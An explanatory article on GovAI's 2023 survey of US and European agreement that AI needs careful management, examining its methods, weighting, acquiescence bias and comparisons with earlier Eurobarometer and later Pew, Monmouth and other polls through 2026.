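# GovAI's 2023 survey of US and European attitudes to managing AI

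## What did the 2023 survey ask, and what did it find?

In January and February 2023, a team led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries about artificial intelligence. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues reported in *Preliminary Survey Results*, a blog post of 17 April 2023, that 91% of respondents agreed that "Artificial Intelligence (AI) is a technology that requires careful management." They also reported that agreement had grown from 83% of Americans in 2018 and 88% of Europeans in 2017. The survey was much longer, but the post covers only this question.

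GovAI is a nonprofit that studies how governments and companies can handle the risks of AI, especially threats to security. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, founded it in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI, it became independent in 2021 after Dafoe took a senior post at the AI company DeepMind and Oxford ruled out a dual appointment.

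### Where the question came from

The careful-management question predates GovAI and was originally about robots. It comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion surveys in EU member states. In 2012, 91% of the Europeans polled agreed that robots require careful management, as did 89% in late 2014, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015).

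The question first mentioned AI in March 2017, when pollsters for the European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017) asked almost 28,000 people how far they agreed that "robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management". Across the EU, 53% totally agreed and 35% tended to agree. The 2023 post uses the combined 88% as its European starting point. Overall agreement varied considerably by country, with 96% in the Netherlands and 75% in Romania, according to the table in GovAI's *Appendix C* to the 2018 survey.

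For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe put the same question to 2,000 US adults in June 2018, through the polling firm YouGov, to compare Americans with Europeans. To test whether the wording mattered, they showed each respondent one of three statements, chosen at random, about "AI and robots", "AI" or "robots". Agreement was 81.5%, 84.4% and 82.0% respectively. If the wording made no difference, gaps at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time, so Zhang and Dafoe treated the three versions as equivalent and pooled the answers.

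Zhang and Dafoe reported that 82% of Americans agreed in 2018, whereas Dreksler and colleagues gave the figure as 83%. Averaging the three groups gives about 82.6%, which rounds to 83%. The 82% probably comes from adding two rounded figures, the 52% who totally agreed and the 30% who tended to agree. By either figure, Americans agreed less often than EU residents, partly because 12% of Americans chose "I don't know", a larger share than in any EU country.

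Of the Americans surveyed in 2018, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, with most of the rest neutral. They rated harm from AI as less likely and less severe than most of the other global risks that Zhang and Dafoe listed, such as cyber attacks or extreme weather. Yet they considered all thirteen AI governance problems in the survey important, from data privacy to autonomous weapons. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49% had that much confidence in the US military. Only 27% had as much confidence in the federal government to manage AI. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would outperform the typical human at almost all economically relevant tasks. More people expected such machines to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (26%).

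### How the 2023 survey worked

GovAI ran the 2023 survey with collaborators at Cornell, Syracuse, the University of Pennsylvania and the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. YouGov, which had also carried out the 2018 survey, questioned 4,000 American adults online between 17 January and 8 February. Deltapoll questioned 10,500 adults in Europe between 17 January and 28 February. The survey included two attention checks to catch people who click through without reading, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed both. That removed 1,150 of the Europeans, leaving 9,350. Britain contributed 3,144 of these; France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain just under 900 each; and Greece, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden around 450 each.

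The 4,000 Americans included 775 people whom YouGov had already interviewed in 2018. These people form a panel, a group that researchers question more than once so they can see who changed their minds. The 2023 post instead compares repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters put the same question to a fresh sample each time. This method can show that the population's views have shifted, but not which individuals changed their views or in what direction. Dreksler and colleagues held the panel results back for a later report.

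Respondents read a definition before they answered. It described AI as computer systems that carry out tasks or take decisions for which people "usually require human intelligence", and added that these systems can do so "without explicit human instructions". The 2018 survey had used the same two sentences, followed there by five examples of what AI already did, such as translating languages or blocking spam. The definition printed in the 2023 post has no examples. Respondents then said how far they agreed with the statement about careful management, with five options:

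- totally agree
- tend to agree
- tend to disagree
- totally disagree
- I don't know

The answer options match those used in 2017 and 2018 and include no middle position. Someone with only a faint inclination either way has to choose a side or say they don't know.

A sample like this rarely matches the population, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others. If women over 65 make up a tenth of the country but a twentieth of the sample, each of them counts double. The weighting differed between the two regions and was more thorough in the US.

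YouGov built a target group from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's large annual survey of households. It interviewed 4,095 people and kept the 4,000 who best matched this group on gender, age, race and education. It then estimated how closely each person resembled the target group (a "propensity score" based on age, gender, race, years of education and region), sorted people into ten bands by that score and adjusted each band to its proper size. Finally, it adjusted the sample to match how Americans voted for president in 2016 and 2020, and the population's mix of gender, age, race and education taken together. The 2018 procedure was nearly identical, except that 2016 was the only presidential vote to match.

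For Europe, the researchers computed the weights themselves using raking. This method adjusts the weights until the age groups have the right sizes, then does the same for gender, which throws the age groups slightly off, so it repeats both steps until both fit. The weights matched only age and gender within each country, so if people who answer online surveys in Poland or Italy have more schooling than other people there, the weights do not correct for it. A second weight scaled each country to its population. Without it, the British would have counted for far too much, because they made up a third of the European sample but only about a sixth of the ten countries' population.

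The headline 91% is an average of the US and European figures weighted by sample size, which gives Europe about 70% of the weight. The weighting barely affects the result because the two figures are almost the same.

### The results

In the United States, 91% of respondents agreed with the statement, as did 92% in Europe. The table shows these figures alongside the earlier ones. The 2023 "tend to agree" figures are total agreement minus the share who totally agreed.

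| Population | Year | Totally agree | Tend to agree | Total agreement | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (28 countries) | 2017 | 53% | 35% | 88% | 5% |
| Ten European countries | 2023 | 68% | 24% | 92% | about the same |
| United States | 2018 | 52% | 30% | 83% | 12% |
| United States | 2023 | 71% | 20% | 91% | about 6% |

In their summary, Dreksler and colleagues called the American change an "8% increase". They meant 8 percentage points, from 83% in 2018 to 91%, and said so further down. The relative increase was closer to 10%. The European change was just under 4 percentage points.

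Overall agreement had little room to rise, and the larger change was in how strongly people agreed. The share who totally agreed rose by 19 points in the United States and 15 in Europe, while the share who answered "tend to agree" fell by about 10 points in each place. So in Europe, most of the change was among people who would have counted as agreeing in either year. In the United States, overall agreement also rose because "I don't know" answers fell by six points. Disagreement was rare throughout, at 6% of Americans in 2018 and, according to a list of polls by the research group AI Impacts, 3% in 2023. These shifts may not reflect a real change of opinion, since the two European surveys differed in more than their dates, and the 2017 statement covered robots as well as AI.

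The survey recorded opinion at the very start of the public excitement over chatbots, before the most prominent warnings about AI. Interviews began about seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI into everyday conversation, on 30 November 2022. They ended five weeks before the release of its more capable successor model, GPT-4, in the US and two weeks before it in Europe. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone who read the 2023 post when it appeared in April had probably heard a month of argument about that letter, but the respondents had answered before it was published.

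### What the authors concluded

Dreksler and colleagues wrote that people in both regions "are increasingly aware" of the importance of managing AI with care. The word "aware" goes a little beyond the data, because it implies that the people who agreed were right. They concluded more cautiously that, at the very least, the public does not seem to want AI handled in the spirit of "move fast and break things", Facebook's motto until 2014. They did not claim to know what people wanted instead, and said that AI developers, policymakers, academic researchers and civil society groups had to work out which kind of management or regulation would satisfy the public.

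They also conceded in a footnote that this type of question "invites consent from respondents", so they put more weight on the change over time than on the level of agreement. The post was meant as the first of several short releases ahead of a full report. They planned for the report to cover how the 775 panel members had answered five years later, how familiarity with AI and demographic traits related to people's views, and which problems with AI worried people most.

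Two of the eight authors changed jobs during the project. Dafoe joined DeepMind, which builds AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and joint senior author with Baobao Zhang, went on leave to work at the US Department of Defense. The authors declared no conflicts of interest and listed these safeguards. The team had fixed the project's scope and received its funding before either man moved. Neither could veto the survey's content, its sample or the reporting of the results, and neither saw the data before publication. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI ran the survey and had the final say on what it asked.

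## Had agreement really grown since 2017 and 2018?

Agreement grew in the United States, but most of the rise came from fewer people answering "I don't know". In Europe it may not have grown at all. The European comparison was between an online survey and face-to-face interviews, and when the European Commission's pollsters repeated their own question in 2024, agreement had fallen.

### The United States

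Random samples differ a little from each other even when opinion stays the same. The standard error measures how large these accidental differences usually are. For two percentages from separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who agreed (0.83 in 2018 and 0.91 in 2023), and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of respondents (2,000 and 4,000). The standard error is 0.0095, or just under 1 percentage point. Chance seldom produces a difference of more than two standard errors, and the 8-point rise is more than eight standard errors. The formula assumes simple random samples, and weighted samples are less precise. But even if weighting had halved the effective size of both samples, the standard error would be only about 1.3 points.

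The 2018 figure of 83% needs a small correction because it averages all three versions of the statement, whereas the 2023 statement was only about AI. GovAI's *Appendix B* to the 2018 survey reports that 84.4% of the 667 people who saw the AI version agreed, so the like-for-like rise is between 6 and 7 points. The smaller group raises the standard error to about 1.5 points, but chance is still a poor explanation for the rise.

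The "I don't know" answers make more difference. The table shows the American results with and without them. The 2023 calculation uses AI Impacts' figure of 3% for those who disagreed, which leaves about 6% who said they didn't know.

| | 2018, all three versions | 2018, AI version | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 83% | 84% | 91% |
| Totally agree | 52% | 54% | 71% |
| Don't know | 12% | 11% | about 6% |
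| Agree, among those with an opinion | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Totally agree, among those with an opinion | 59% | 60% | 76% |

Among people with an opinion, agreement was already so high in 2018 that it had little room to rise. It rose 3 or 4 points from the pooled baseline but only about 2 from the AI version, which is close to what chance could produce. About two-thirds of the original 8-point rise corresponds to the fall in "I don't know" answers, and the rest to a fall in disagreement. But strong agreement still rose by 15 points or more on either baseline, which is about seven standard errors even with the smaller 2018 group.

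Dreksler and colleagues took the fall in "I don't know" answers to mean that individuals were "becoming less uncertain about their views". That is plausible after five years of news about AI, but the fall could also reflect the removal of inattentive respondents. The 2023 survey excluded anyone who failed both attention checks, whereas GovAI's *Appendix A*, which sets out the 2018 method, mentions no such exclusion. In 2018, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept the 2,000 who best matched the population. Some of them were probably not paying much attention. The median respondent took 13 minutes to finish, but the mean was 105 minutes, and GovAI found that people with unusually short or long completion times were more likely to leave boxes unticked in a question about which technologies use AI. Such people may also be more likely to choose "I don't know".

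This can explain only a little of the American rise. YouGov's final selection in 2023 removed at most 95 people. If all 95 had been kept and had answered "I don't know", agreement would still have been about 89%. But YouGov also ran its own attention checks, and Dreksler and colleagues did not report how many people those checks removed.

The 775 panel members could also have skewed the result, because they had answered a long survey about AI before and may have had firmer opinions than other Americans. But even if all of them agreed in 2023, about 89% of the other 3,225 respondents must have agreed to produce the overall 91%, ignoring weights. That 89% is still well above the 2018 figure.

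The lead-in to the statement also changed. In 2018, respondents read the definition with its five examples, said whether they supported developing AI, and then answered the careful-management question. In 2023, the researchers dropped the examples and generally randomised the order of the questions. Someone who has just read that AI blocks spam and recommends films may feel less strongly about managing it than someone who has read only that it can act "without explicit human instructions". Nobody tested this, but it may account for part of the rise in strong agreement. However, some of the 2018 examples were serious, such as diagnosing skin cancer, and 15 points would be a large effect for a few lines of introduction.

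The panel could have provided better evidence, because it would show how people who had no opinion in 2018 answered later. There may have been few of them, about 93 if 12% of the 775 had answered "I don't know". A web search in December 2026 found neither the promised full report nor the panel results.

### Europe

The European comparison is weaker, because the two surveys differed in which countries they covered, what they asked and how they questioned people.

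The choice of countries makes little difference. GovAI published the 2017 answers for each country, so the 2017 result can be calculated for the ten countries in the 2023 survey. Weighted by approximate population, 89% agreed and 54% totally agreed, against 88% and 53% across the whole EU. A simple average of the ten countries also gives 89% agreement, so the exact population figures are not important. In these ten countries, agreement rose by 3 points by 2023 and strong agreement by 14. With around ten thousand people in each sample, the standard error is roughly half a point, so chance is not a good explanation for these rises either.

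The change of wording is harder to dismiss. In GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe described the differences between the three versions in the 2018 wording experiment as "statistically indistinguishable from zero". They scored answers from −2 for "totally disagree" to 2 for "totally agree". The AI version averaged 1.49, "AI and robots" was 0.03 lower and "robots" 0.09 lower. If the wording had no effect, gaps at least this large would arise by chance 15% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold for a significant result.

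That justifies pooling the American answers, but it does not show that wording has no effect. In Europe, the wording changed from both technologies to AI alone. In the experiment, agreement was 2.9 points higher with the AI version than with "AI and robots". Each group had about 660 people, giving a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true effect could be between a fall of 1 point and a rise of 7. Agreement in Europe rose by only 3 points, so wording alone could have produced the whole rise. It could hardly explain the 14-point European rise in strong agreement, however, because strong agreement differed by only 2 points in the experiment.

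The experiment also took place in one country and one language, more than four years before ChatGPT. By early 2023, people may have associated "AI" with different things and distinguished it more sharply from robots. Dreksler and colleagues wrote that agreement had increased "whilst holding constant the question phrasing". This is true of the United States if the AI version is the baseline, but not of Europe.

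Survey mode, or how pollsters put their questions, may also have affected the comparison. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, confirm that interviewers conducted the whole 2017 survey face to face. Mode can shift answers in different directions. People may find it awkward to disagree with a statement that an interviewer has just read out, which would have raised agreement in 2017 and hidden some later growth. The 2023 survey showed "I don't know" as an option, which probably encouraged people to choose it. In 2024, Eurobarometer interviewers accepted that answer only from people who volunteered it. If they followed the same rule in 2017, this difference would also have made the rise look smaller than it was.

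Differences in who took part could have had the opposite effect. Eurobarometer interviewers generally visit randomly chosen households, so they can reach people who would never fill in an online questionnaire. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) found that people with more years of education were more likely to agree that robots and AI need careful management. Agreement was also higher among those aged 15 to 24 (87%) than among those over 55 (83%). Online samples tend to contain too many educated people, and the European weights in 2023 did not correct for this. This could have raised agreement in the 2023 survey, especially in countries such as Romania where fewer people agreed to begin with.

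The attention checks mattered much more in Europe, where they excluded 11% of respondents. If these people had been clicking at random, about 40% of them would have agreed, because two of the five options count as agreement. Including them would then have lowered the European result from 92% to about 86%, which is below the 2017 figure. Even if 65% of them had agreed, the 3-point rise would have disappeared. Removing them was reasonable, since random clicks don't reflect opinions. But the 2017 interviews had no obvious equivalent, and this decision could have changed the result by more than the apparent rise.

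### What Eurobarometer found in 2024

Eurobarometer's own results are a better guide to the trend in Europe, because the method changed much less. Agreement fell from 91% in 2012 to 89% in 2014, in Robohub's figures, and then to 88% in 2017, when the statement first included AI. In April and May 2024, pollsters asked 26,415 people in the EU's 27 member states whether they agreed with the 2017 statement, and 84% did. Strong agreement slipped from 53% to 51%, and disagreement rose by 5 points to 12%.

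The European Commission described this result rather loosely. Its 2025 press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence*, says 84% of Europeans think AI requires careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". The statement that people agreed with covered robots as well as AI and did not mention privacy, transparency or work. Those topics came up in a separate question about workplace rules, where 82% considered it important to protect workers' privacy and 75% wanted more transparency when employers use digital technology to make decisions about staff.

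Changes in method explain little of the fall. The 2024 interviews were still face to face, except for some held by video in Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Finland and Malta. Agreement rose in at least three of these countries (Denmark, Finland and Malta), so video interviews are an unlikely cause. Britain had left the EU by 2024, but its 2017 agreement of 91% was only slightly above average, and leaving it out lowers the 2017 result by about 0.4 points, a tenth of the fall.

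The 2024 questionnaire was mostly about work. Before they reached the statement, respondents heard that employers can use AI to monitor and evaluate workers, and answered questions about their skills and their employer. They also heard examples of robots, including automatic supermarket tills and machines that help surgeons. Thinking about supermarket tills might make people see little need for careful management, while thinking about an employer who monitors staff might make them see more. It is hard to guess which effect would be stronger.

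A more telling clue comes from the other statements in the same list. Four of the nine also appeared in 2017, and agreement with all four fell:

| Statement about robots and AI | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| They require careful management | 88% | 84% |
| They are a good thing for society | 68% | 63% |
| They will destroy more jobs than they create | 74% | 66% |
| They steal people's jobs | 72% | 66% |

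The share of Europeans who called AI good for society did not rise, and neither did the share who said that it steals jobs. The first should have risen if people had simply become more relaxed about AI, and the second if they had become more worried. This suggests that people may have become less ready to agree with statements of any kind, perhaps because five new ones had made the list longer. Alternatively, opinion may really have become more moderate, with less fear for jobs and less enthusiasm.

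The differences between countries count against a purely technical explanation. Agreement fell in 20 of the 27 countries, including by 11 points in Cyprus, 9 in Bulgaria and 8 in Romania, where only 67% now agreed. But it rose in the other seven, including from 92% to 97% in Finland and from 93% to 95% in Sweden, where strong agreement climbed from 75% to 83%. A longer list of statements should have had a similar effect everywhere, unless people in some countries are much more sensitive to it. So at least some of the change was probably a real shift in opinion.

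Even a real fall in agreement about careful management would not reliably show that Europeans were growing more comfortable with the technology. Gnambs and Appel analysed more than 80,000 interviews from the 2012, 2014 and 2017 surveys and found that attitudes to robots became more negative. The average of their general score, which combined three questions on a scale from 0 to 9, fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 5.79 in 2017. Agreement about careful management also drifted down over those five years.

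The 92% from early 2023 therefore looks odd. A straight line between Eurobarometer's 2017 and 2024 results would put agreement at about 85% at that time. The gap in strong agreement is wider, with 68% in the 2023 survey and 51% in Eurobarometer's just over a year later. European opinion may have surged after ChatGPT appeared and then fallen back, but no survey in the series was carried out at the right time to show this. Differences in sampling, wording and attention checks are a simpler explanation for much of the gap. There is therefore little evidence that agreement was growing in Europe. The evidence for the US is stronger, because it comes from surveys that the same polling firm ran five years apart using the same mode and answer options.

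## What does agreement that AI needs careful management show?

People who disagree about AI policy can all agree that AI requires careful management, because the statement doesn't specify who should manage it, what rules should apply or what trade-offs to accept. Someone who wants AI banned can agree with it, as can an engineer who thinks companies should test their own products or a politician who wants a licensing agency. To reject it, they would have to think that AI needs no management or that careless management is enough. A very high level of agreement also doesn't depend on any special worry about AI, since 91% of Europeans agreed with the same statement about robots in 2012.

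In 2017, 17% of Romanians and 16% of Hungarians disagreed that AI needs careful management, compared with 3% of the Dutch, according to the country table in GovAI's appendix to the 2018 survey. But disagreement is usually so rare that agreement mainly shows that people reject the extreme position that AI can be left unmanaged.

### How much of the agreement comes from the format?

Questions that ask people to agree or disagree are prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Researchers usually test for this by showing half the sample the opposite statement, for example that AI does not require careful management. If 90% agreed with the original and 30% with its opposite, the total would be 120%, so at least 20% of people would agree with whichever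 statement they were shown.

Neither the 2018 report nor the 2023 post includes such a test of the careful-management question. The 2018 experiment changed the technology in the statement but not its direction. The closest thing to a test of the format came in June 2023, when the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When asked whether they agreed with the statement, 59% said yes, and when asked whether they supported it, 58% did, so the word "agree" made little difference. But both questions presented a single statement for approval, so acquiescence could have raised both results.

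Other evidence suggests that acquiescence is not the main reason agreement is so high. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 GovAI review of polling by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, cites an international survey from October 2022 in which Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that AI regulation is not needed. Respondents had to disagree to express support for regulation, and 71% disagreed, while 17% agreed.

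Americans in the 2018 survey were also willing to reject a statement. Only 27% agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, and 49% disagreed, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). Suppose that everyone in that 27% would have agreed with anything. Without them, 77% of the remaining respondents (56 of 73 percentage points) would still have agreed that AI needs careful management. This is only a rough guide, because people may agree more readily with a bland statement than with one about jobs.

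### Does the change over time answer the objection?

In the footnote where they conceded that the question invites consent, Dreksler and colleagues argued that a rise in agreement under constant wording still points to a shift in opinion. Their reasoning amounts to a subtraction. Let $A$ be measured agreement, $T$ the share of people who really hold the view, and $b$ the number of points that the format adds. Then

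$$A_{2023} - A_{2018} = (T_{2023} - T_{2018}) + (b_{2023} - b_{2018})$$

If the format adds the same amount in both years, the last term is zero and the measured change is real.

This argument works best for strong agreement in the United States, where the polling firm, survey mode and answer options stayed the same. People who go along with a statement half-heartedly probably choose "tend to agree", so acquiescence is unlikely to have caused the 19-point rise in "totally agree" responses.

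The evidence for a change in attitudes is weaker for overall agreement. In the US, most of the rise in agreement matched a fall in "I don't know" answers, and people without firm views are the most likely to agree with whatever statement they read. After weeks of headlines about ChatGPT, some of them may have felt they should have an opinion and picked the obvious one. In Europe, the question format could easily have affected answers differently in the two years, because people answered an interviewer in 2017 but responded on a screen in 2023.

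The defence in the footnote also applies only to the change in agreement. Subtracting one figure from another doesn't remove any bias in the 91%, yet the post's summary describes that level as "an overwhelming consensus". Dreksler and colleagues planned to discuss in a later technical report how the level should be interpreted.

### Careful management and government regulation

Asking the same people about something more specific avoids much of this difficulty. In April and May 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students at the end of a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2022). Most of the students had worked in technical fields. Everyone answered separate questions about whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government",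 so that the researchers could distinguish the view that someone should govern AI from views about who should do it.

Both groups strongly supported careful management. Support for government regulation was far lower, although it exceeded opposition. For most specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, public support for regulation was just under 50%, and many people were neutral. The exception was autonomous weapons, which a majority wanted regulated. Acquiescence bias cannot easily explain the gap between management and regulation, because the same people answered both questions on the same five-point scale, so it should have raised both results.

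Views about government seem to partly explain why people who are more cautious about AI aren't always more supportive of government regulation. Older and more conservative people were less supportive of using AI, but they were also less willing to let the government regulate it. The students supported careful management more than the public did, by 0.28 points on the scale, but their support for government regulation differed from the public's by only 0.02 points.

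A similar gap between support for careful management and support for regulation appeared in early 2023. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) surveyed 805 Americans by phone between 26 and 30 January, while GovAI's survey was still under way. In the poll, 55% favoured and 41% opposed a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. If 91% of Americans wanted careful management, then at least 36% wanted it without favouring the agency.

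Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 Americans almost the same question for Rethink Priorities on 14 April. Their report, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimates that 70% were in favour and 21% against. AI Impacts lists two similar polls from March, by the research firm Public First and the think tank Data for Progress. The last column of the table leaves out people who did not take a side.

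| Poll in 2023 | Proposal | For | Against | Neither | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, January | Agency like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Public First, March | New agency like the FDA | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | Dedicated AI agency | 62% | 27% | 11% | 70% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Agency like the FDA | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |

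The January and April questions differed mainly in their answer options, but this does not explain the 15-point gap in support for an agency. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, whereas Elsey and Moss used an online questionnaire with more graded answers. Their 70% includes people who only "leaned yes", according to Dreksler and colleagues' 2025 review, but people with a faint preference also had to pick a side in Monmouth's phone poll. Leaving out the undecided widens the gap to about 20 points.

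Chance is an unlikely explanation too, since the phone poll's margin of error was 5.7 points. Opinion may have shifted, because GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause both appeared between the two polls. The samples also differed. Monmouth drew a random national sample, while Elsey and Moss recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and adjusted the results to match the population. We can't tell from these two polls alone how much of the gap comes from a change of opinion and how much from the difference in method.

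Greater fear of AI does not explain the higher support in April. Only 9% of January respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in April. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, suggested that the January poll may have drawn negative answers because it used a "relatively scary" definition of AI, which mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". If the definition did frighten people, it did not lead to unusually high support for an agency.

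A statement with an attractive purpose can get more agreement than any of these proposals. In November 2022, 82% of Americans in the *Harris AI Poll* from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, agreed that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection". Two months later, only 55% favoured the FDA-like agency. MITRE had asked about the protection that regulation could bring, without specifying a regulator.

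### Supporting AI and trusting its managers

People can want AI managed carefully without opposing its development. In the 2018 survey, 83% agreed that AI needs careful management, while 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed developing it. Even if all the opponents were among the 83%, at least 61% of the sample wanted careful management and did not oppose development. At least 24% wanted careful management and also supported development, since 83% and 41% add up to 124%.

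O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found the same combination in their 2021 survey. People who had higher incomes, worked in analytical jobs or lived in urban areas were more supportive of using AI and more likely to want it carefully managed and regulated. The students they surveyed supported its use much more than the public did, by 1.17 points on the five-point scale, even though they also supported careful management more strongly.

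Agreement that AI needs careful management also doesn't show who people think should manage it. In 2018, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 27% for the federal government, according to Dreksler and colleagues' 2025 review. The figure was 28% for the United Nations and 39% for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other groups together. A large majority wanted AI to be carefully managed, but none of these groups had the confidence of half the public.

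People can support regulation while having little confidence in the regulator. In an April 2023 Fox News poll of registered voters, also on AI Impacts' list, 76% said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 39% had a great deal of confidence or some confidence in its ability to do so properly. Voters who held both views may have wanted a better regulator, or preferred an imperfect one to none.

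### What would satisfy the public?

Dreksler and colleagues were right to leave open which kind of management would satisfy the public. But when they refer to the demands of a "public consensus", they assume that people who agree on careful management want compatible things. More specific polls make this doubtful. In the Monmouth University Poll, 70% of Democrats favoured an FDA-like agency, compared with 36% of Republicans.

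Even a single poll can be hard to turn into policy. In an Ipsos poll from late April 2023, 74% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to obtain licences or certifications. Yet only 38% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, and 49% wanted a minor one. A policymaker could cite the first result to argue for a powerful regulator and the other two to argue against one.

Whether policymakers should follow such answers is also a political question. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe a choice between regulating on expert advice despite public scepticism and holding back even though opinion may change as AI's effects become clearer. They recommend discussions in which people learn about the costs and trade-offs before judging, and also help shape the options from their own experience. University of Maryland researchers did part of this for the Program for Public Consultation's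 *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), briefing 3,610 registered voters before asking about specific proposals.

In the 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues warn that pollsters rarely tell people what trade-offs a policy would involve or whether it is feasible. The careful-management statement has this weakness, because people can agree with it without accepting higher prices or slower progress. When pollsters do mention a trade-off, the public does not always choose caution. In one Ipsos poll from April 2023, 75% considered "unchecked development of AI" a bigger risk than regulation that slowed it down. In another that month, people split almost evenly, 43% to 42%, over whether AI's potential benefits outweighed the potential job losses.

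The 2025 review also warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question. In early April 2023, for example, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in some AI development after YouGov showed them a message in favour. About a week later, YouGov tried three other versions and found support between 58% and 61%, including 60% when it added a short opposing argument. Elsey and Moss then tried a more neutral version, which mentioned that technology leaders disagreed, and estimated support at 51%.

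Political behaviour is even harder to infer from these answers. Dreksler and colleagues examined a database of AI surveys for the review and found that 88% of questions concerned beliefs and judgements, and only 7% behaviour. They also found too little research on how people weigh AI policy against other political issues, or on whether people's attitudes affect what they do. The April 2023 poll by Elsey and Moss suggests that the gap between attitudes and behaviour could be large. In that poll, 70% favoured an FDA-like regulator, but 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

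## Did opinion from 2023 to 2026 follow the same path?

The 2023 post made no explicit forecast, but it stressed that agreement was growing, so a reader could have expected the majority for caution to last, concern to keep rising, and both to lead to demand for binding rules. The majority lasted. Among Americans, concern jumped during 2023 and then levelled off overall, although it kept rising among young adults. By 2026 most Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and a growing majority doubted that it could regulate AI well.

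### Did the majority for caution last?

None of the American polls below repeats the careful-management question, so they can only show whether the same attitude appears in answers to other questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026 for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. In it, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were unsure.

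A Fox News poll of voters in January 2026 gave similar results, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of those polled, 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. Almost nobody was undecided, and the 33% is close to the 35% in Pew's survey who either approved of the pace or weren't sure.

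These questions still don't involve a trade-off. In another 2026 poll, Fox News came closer by asking voters which goal AI regulation should put first, and 80% chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. The wording probably helped, since few people want to oppose the public interest, but respondents at least had to choose between caution and something else they might want.

Caution about AI did not turn into rejection of it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and 50% disagreed. Many cautious people also use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different.

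### Did concern keep growing?

The best American series comes from Pew, which has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Acquiescence bias should matter little, because the question doesn't ask people to agree with a statement and Pew varies the order of the first two answers. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the latest wave covers 3,488 adults.

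| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. GovAI's interviews took place early in this period, so opinion may have shifted before, during or after them. Since August 2023 the result has stayed between 50% and 52%, and chance alone could produce differences that small.

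The total stayed level, but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Older adults were much more worried than young adults in 2023, but that pattern had largely disappeared by 2026.

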